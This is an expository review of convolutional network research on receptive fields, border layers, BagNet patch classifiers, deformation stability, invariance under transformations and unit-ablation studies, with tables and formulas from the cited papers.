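*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that ImageNet accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of field width among well-known classifiers with theoretical fields of 195 to 3,039 pixels. The paper conjectures that recognising objects requires a large field, but explains that this comparison can't prove it because networks with wider fields also tend to have more layers. The networks also differ in the number of filters per layer and in whether they have shortcuts or batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's responses. Separating these factors would require varying the filter sizes and strides within a single architecture.

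Over most of this range, the fields are already larger than the image, so widening them takes in no more pixels. Most of the gain must come from something else that differs between the networks, probably depth.

In Kong and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the measured receptive fields of all three small models covered the whole image, but the models differed in accuracy. This also suggests that the width of the field matters little once it is large.

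### Layers that receive no new pixels

Field size is more informative when compared with the size of the image. Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021), in *Size Matters*, trained VGG networks on the 32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10. They fitted each layer with a *probe*, a simple linear classifier that shows how well the layer's responses separate the categories. Probe accuracy rose from layer to layer up to what they call the *border layer*, the first layer whose input already has a field larger than the image. From there on, the central positions have access to every pixel, and further layers hardly improve the classification.

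The size of the object mattered more than the size of the image. When the researchers placed the small photographs at random positions on a black 160 × 160 canvas, the late layers still contributed little. When they enlarged the photographs to 160 × 160, the improvement spread over more of the network.

Enlarging a photograph can improve a classifier's accuracy even though it adds no detail. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32, VGG-16 reached 15% of its normal accuracy. When trained on the same shrunken images enlarged to 224 × 224, it reached 66%.

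Residual networks fit the pattern less well, because their layers kept improving the probes well past the border. Shortcuts carry features with small fields to later layers, which can still combine them into new features. ResNet-18 classified 84.6% of 32-pixel images correctly with its shortcuts and 79.1% without them. But shortcuts did not fully make up for an oversized field. A version of ResNet-18 with less early downsampling, whose field was 109 pixels wide instead of 413, reached 92.0%.

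Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, found that the rule also works for residual networks if one calculates the border from the path with the smallest receptive field. They checked this on networks with narrow and wide filters side by side. Probe accuracy levelled off at the border for the narrow-filter path, while the border for the wide-filter path had no visible effect.

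They then cut off each network at its border layer and attached a classifier there. Average accuracy over ten training runs rose for every network they tried, although the shortened networks had fewer weights. This improvement can be predicted before training from only the architecture and the image size. This also explains why ResNet-50's 483-pixel field does no harm on ordinary photographs. The path that takes every shortcut has a field of 11 pixels, and the 3 × 3 filter in the last block widens it to only 75.

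Richter and Pal (2022) applied the idea to ImageNet in *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance*. They calculated the smallest-path field for each layer and compared the largest with the image width. In several popular networks, this field was wider than the image, so they removed some downsampling to make the field grow more slowly. The table shows the results for six EfficientNets, a family of compact convolutional networks. After the change, the field was 203 pixels wide in all of them.

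| Network | Image width | Original field | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 224 | 299 | 77.1% | 78.5% | 0.42 → 1.78 |
| B1 | 240 | 299 | 79.1% | 80.6% | 0.74 → 1.67 |
| B2 | 260 | 299 | 80.1% | 81.2% | 1.06 → 2.46 |
| B3 | 300 | 299 | 81.6% | 82.8% | 1.96 → 4.41 |
| B4 | 380 | 299 | 82.9% | 83.3% | 4.66 → 11.2 |
| B5 | 456 | 299 | 83.6% | 83.8% | 10.8 → 25.8 |

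All six networks improved, but the pattern only partly supports the explanation. In B3, B4 and B5, the receptive field already fitted inside the image, so no layers should have been idle. B3 nevertheless gained about as much as B2. The modified networks also do at least twice as much computation, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. The unmodified B1 is more accurate than the modified B0 and needs less than half the computation, although it has more weights. The experiments that removed layers are better evidence, because those networks became more accurate while using less computation.

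### Classifying from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested whether high accuracy requires a wide receptive field. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which don't widen the field. In the resulting *BagNets*, each unit of the last convolutional layer has a receptive field only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide.

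A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear classifier turns them into a score for every category. The network then averages the scores over all patches, regardless of their position. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

With 17-pixel patches, the correct category was among the top five answers for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as for AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, which each cover about 2% of a 224-pixel image, the figure was 87.6%. Zeiler and Fergus's network got 83.5% with layer-5 fields 139 pixels wide, but it was trained with older, less effective methods. EfficientNet-B0, whose fields are not restricted to small patches, gets 93.3%.

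Because the scores add up, one can see exactly which patches produced an answer. The patches with the most evidence for "tench", a large fish, often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. People tend to hold the fish up for the camera, so fingers are a good clue.

This proves that small patches are enough for fairly accurate classification, but not that ordinary networks rely on them. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared BagNets with several standard classifiers. The correlation between the category scores of BagNets and VGG-16 was 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17 and 0.88 for 33. Brendel and Bethge considered this only a first hint. Two accurate classifiers will agree on many photographs even if they reach their answers differently.

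Brendel and Bethge got better evidence by covering parts of the image. They used the BagNets' scores to choose 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and masked them before showing the image to another network. Masking the squares chosen with the 17-pixel BagNet lowered the average probability of ResNet-50's leading category to 0.263, compared with 0.379 for squares chosen with DeepLIFT, a method that has full access to ResNet-50's weights. The regions that affect a BagNet's classification evidently affect ResNet-50's as well.

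They also tested whether distant parts of an image affect the category score independently. They masked several separate squares one at a time, added up the resulting changes in the score, and compared the total with the change from masking all the squares at once. In a BagNet, the two are equal if the squares are far enough apart. In VGG-16, they were similar for squares more than about 30 pixels apart, but the differences were larger in deeper and more accurate networks. VGG-16 therefore behaves much like a BagNet, while ResNets and DenseNets use relationships between distant parts more.

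Brendel and Bethge also scrambled photographs into textures that keep local features but destroy the overall shape. People found many of these images hard to recognise, while VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. However, the scrambling method works by matching statistics of a network's hidden features, so VGG-16's success may partly reflect how the images were made.

A wide receptive field is therefore poor evidence that a classifier uses an object's global shape. Training on ImageNet favors any feature that helps distinguish its categories, and local features alone can distinguish many of them. Still, the interactions in deeper networks suggest that these networks use some larger-scale structure, which may explain part of the remaining gap in accuracy.

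### Stability to smooth deformations

Deep networks may succeed because they learn to ignore small, smooth distortions, such as a slight change in the shape of a face. The one-pixel failures that Azulay and Weiss found seem to contradict this. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) object that such tests either cropped the images or made them unlike the training data.

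They used random *diffeomorphisms* instead, which are smooth deformations that move neighbouring pixels by similar amounts without tearing or folding the image. The typical displacement was one pixel. They then compared the effect of a deformation with that of random noise:

R = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩

Here f(x) is the network's output for image x, τx is the deformed image, and η is noise that changes the pixels as much as a typical deformation does. The brackets stand for the median over images and over random deformations or noise. If R is 1, the network is as sensitive to deformations as to noise. A smaller R means it is more stable to deformations relative to noise.

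Petrini and colleagues trained 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, from simple fully connected networks to EfficientNets. The correlation between the logarithms of R and the test error was 0.97, and the relationship was approximately

test error ≈ 0.2 × √R

An R of 0.25 therefore goes with an error of about 10%, and an R of 0.01 with an error of about 2%.

Before training, R was close to 1 at every depth in all the architectures tested. In modern networks, training usually lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.1, and it fell steadily from layer to layer. The drop required at least about 1,000 training images, and more images lowered R further. Data augmentation made only a modest difference. In a fully connected network with four hidden layers, R rose during training.

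A low R doesn't necessarily mean that a network is very stable to deformations. Suppose a deformation changes the output of each of two networks by 2, on a scale where the outputs for two unrelated images differ by 100. If noise changes the first network's output by 2 and the second's by 10, R is 1 for the first and (2/10)² = 0.04 for the second. The second network ranks as much more stable only because it is more sensitive to noise.

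In trained networks, Petrini and colleagues found that the ratio predicted accuracy much better than either sensitivity alone, and that more accurate networks tended to be *more* sensitive to noise. Their explanation is that an accurate classifier has to change its output sharply at the boundary between two categories, so random noise has a large effect there. A network that is also insensitive to deformations can learn where these boundaries are from fewer examples.

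A correlation of 0.97 is strong, but the 15 architectures differ in many ways besides R, so the experiment doesn't show that lowering R would make a given network more accurate. Their accuracy also varies widely, so it doesn't show how well R would rank networks with similar accuracy.

### Whether stability requires pooling

Fukushima and LeCun et al. used pooling to make their networks tolerant of small distortions. *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018) tested whether pooling has this effect in trained networks. It compared VGG-type networks that differed only in how they shrank their feature maps, for example by max pooling or by convolutions with a stride of 2.

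They deformed ImageNet photographs by moving 25 control points up to 10 pixels in each direction and smoothly shifting the pixels in between. They then divided the resulting change in a layer's response by the median difference in that layer's response between random pairs of photographs.

Before training, networks with pooling were clearly more stable than those without it. After training, both had almost the same pattern of stability across layers. The networks with pooling became less stable during training, so pooling had apparently made them more tolerant than the task required. This fits Petrini and colleagues' finding that stability alone predicts accuracy poorly.

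Networks without pooling can become stable by learning smooth filters, whose neighbouring weights are similar. Such a filter partly averages its inputs, much as pooling does. Ruderman and colleagues tested this and found that networks that started with smoother random filters were more stable, and that networks trained on more strongly deformed digits learned smoother filters. The differences between architectures remained when the researchers trained on random labels, so a meaningful task seems to make the architectures more alike.

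Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, found a second mechanism. A network can detect versions of a feature, such as the same feature at different angles, in separate channels and combine those channels in the next layer. To separate this from smoothing within filters, they randomly rewired the connections between channels but left each filter unchanged. The rewiring would have made no difference if smoothing explained all of the stability, and R would have stopped falling with depth if combining channels explained all of it. The results were in between, so trained networks use both mechanisms.

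They also explained why pooling can increase sensitivity to noise. Noise of +1 at one position and −1 at the next averages to 0, but if the network rectifies the values first, they become 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. The more positions a unit averages, the more this rectified noise stands out.

Receptive fields and stability were directly linked in a simplified task, where a network had to decide whether two bright pixels on a blank image were closer together than a set distance. In networks without strides, doubling the width of the effective field doubled the sensitivity to noise and cut the sensitivity to deformations to a quarter, so R fell to an eighth. With strides, R fell to a quarter. Natural photographs are much more complicated, and real networks also combine channels, so these exact ratios probably don't carry over.

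### Robust answers without invariant features

A network that learns to recognise blurred objects by training on blurred photographs may not have features that are invariant to blur. Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* that it could instead use some units for sharp images and others for blurred ones. Both strategies work for categories the network has seen blurred, but only invariant features should also help it recognise blurred images of categories it has seen only sharp.

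The researchers gave each training image from some categories, called "seen-transformed", a 50% chance of appearing transformed, and left images from the other categories unaltered. They then tested the network on transformed images from both groups. They used AlexNet on photographs of faces, where each person was a category, and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They trained a separate network for each of the 12 transformations, which included blur, noise, colour changes and rotation.

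To measure invariance, they compared a unit's response to an image, a, with its response to the transformed copy, b:

invariance = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Responses of 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of 0.86, and the score is 0 if one response is 0. The average included only images that activated the unit, so a dead unit would not count as invariant.

They chose the threshold for "active" by silencing units. For each image, silencing all the inactive units (80–90% of the total) reduced overall accuracy by less than 1%, whereas silencing the active ones left accuracy very low. This showed that the measure covered most of the activity that contributes to accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues' rule of counting only the top 1% of a unit's responses left out much of that activity.

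When only a few categories appeared transformed in training, the network classified transformed images from those categories almost perfectly, but its features were barely invariant. It seems to have used the transformation itself to identify the category, just as blur would be enough to identify a person if only that person's face ever appeared blurred. The errors fit this explanation, because the network mostly assigned transformed images from the other categories to the few categories that appeared transformed in training.

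As networks saw more categories transformed during training, their invariance increased, and so did their accuracy on transformed images from the remaining categories. Invariance scores were nearly the same for both groups of categories. Across networks, invariance was correlated with accuracy on the categories never seen transformed, but it was not necessary for accuracy on the categories that had been seen transformed.

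Invariance also depended on the type of transformation, increasing about twice as much for local changes, such as blur, as for geometric ones. For rotation, accuracy on categories the network had not seen rotated rose by only a few percentage points, even when it had seen many others rotated. Some units specialised in upright images and others in rotated ones, with many in between. A classifier trained on rotated images may therefore recognise them well without having rotation-invariant features.

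High accuracy on altered images is thus weak evidence of invariance if the network trained on the same alterations of the same categories, and better evidence if its training included no altered images of those categories. However, each network here handled only one transformation, whereas ordinary training mixes several.

### What removing units adds

A unit's receptive field and invariance describe which part of the image it responds to and how steady its response is when the image is transformed, but not how later layers use that response. Suppose a unit responds perfectly to cats anywhere in the image, but all its outgoing weights are zero. It would score well on every measure in the preceding sections, but deleting it would not change the classifier's output.

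Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units to test whether the selective ones matter more. They defined a channel's class selectivity as

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is its average response to the class it prefers and μ₂ its average response to all other classes. A channel that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then set each channel to zero and recorded how much the network's test loss increased.

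Selectivity did not predict importance well. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was −0.43, so the more selective channels tended to matter slightly less. In a small fully connected network for digits, it was 0.10. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. Removing a unit that was selective for beds hardly changed overall accuracy, but accuracy on one class fell sharply. In a classifier with 365 equally common classes, even a drop of 30 percentage points in one class lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

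Bau and colleagues measured accuracy class by class in their scene classifier. Removing the 20 channels of the last convolutional layer that mattered most for "ski resort" brought accuracy on that class close to chance. When they instead removed the layer's other 492 channels, the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes with 77.7% accuracy, compared with 81.4% when intact, but it could hardly classify anything else.

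The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing a class's top 20 channels lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, where guessing gives 50%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the channels on training images and tested the effect on different ones, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The channels that mattered to many classes also tended to match their labels more closely. Network dissection did not use information about importance, so this is some evidence that its labels identify features the classifier uses.

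Removing units can also give misleading results. If two units do the same job, removing either one has no effect, although the network needs at least one of them. The result also depends on the value that replaces a unit's response. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average response did more damage than setting it to zero, although the average might seem more neutral.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that removing selective units from a trained network can't show whether the network had to learn selective units at all, and argues that testing this requires changing selectivity during training. The paper also notes that removing a selective unit sometimes lowers accuracy on a class other than the one the unit responds to most, while accuracy on other classes may rise.

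Despite these problems, removal experiments can predict some aspects of behaviour. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10 with different settings, then removed more and more channels from each. Networks that withstood this better tended to have higher test accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. Networks that had memorised random labels were more fragile, presumably because they relied on more of their units. The researchers suggested using robustness to channel removal to choose training settings without a separate test set, but they had not yet tried this on more complicated datasets.

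### Explanations that measurements can exclude

A measurement can show what a response could not depend on, even if it doesn't show what the network does with that response. The theoretical receptive field gives the strictest limits. For example, we can tell without removing any units that a BagNet with 33-pixel receptive fields ignores the arrangement of a bicycle's wheels and frame if they are more than 33 pixels apart.

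Exact invariance sets a similar limit. If two images produce identical activations in a hidden layer, and later layers receive only those activations, the classifier must give both images the same answer. Metamers are therefore informative about the final answer, even though researchers construct them from a hidden layer.

Approximate measurements can also be evidence against an explanation. Jang and colleagues' networks recognised transformed images while their invariance scores were low, so invariant features can't have been the reason. But such conclusions depend on the images and transformations tested. A unit that tolerates rotations of 15 degrees may still respond very differently at 90. Similarly, an area that is blank in an occlusion map may still affect the classifier's answer, as in the earlier example of the dog's two eyes. To show that a region inside the theoretical field is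 irrelevant, one would have to change it in many images, alone and together with other regions, and check that the answers stay the same.
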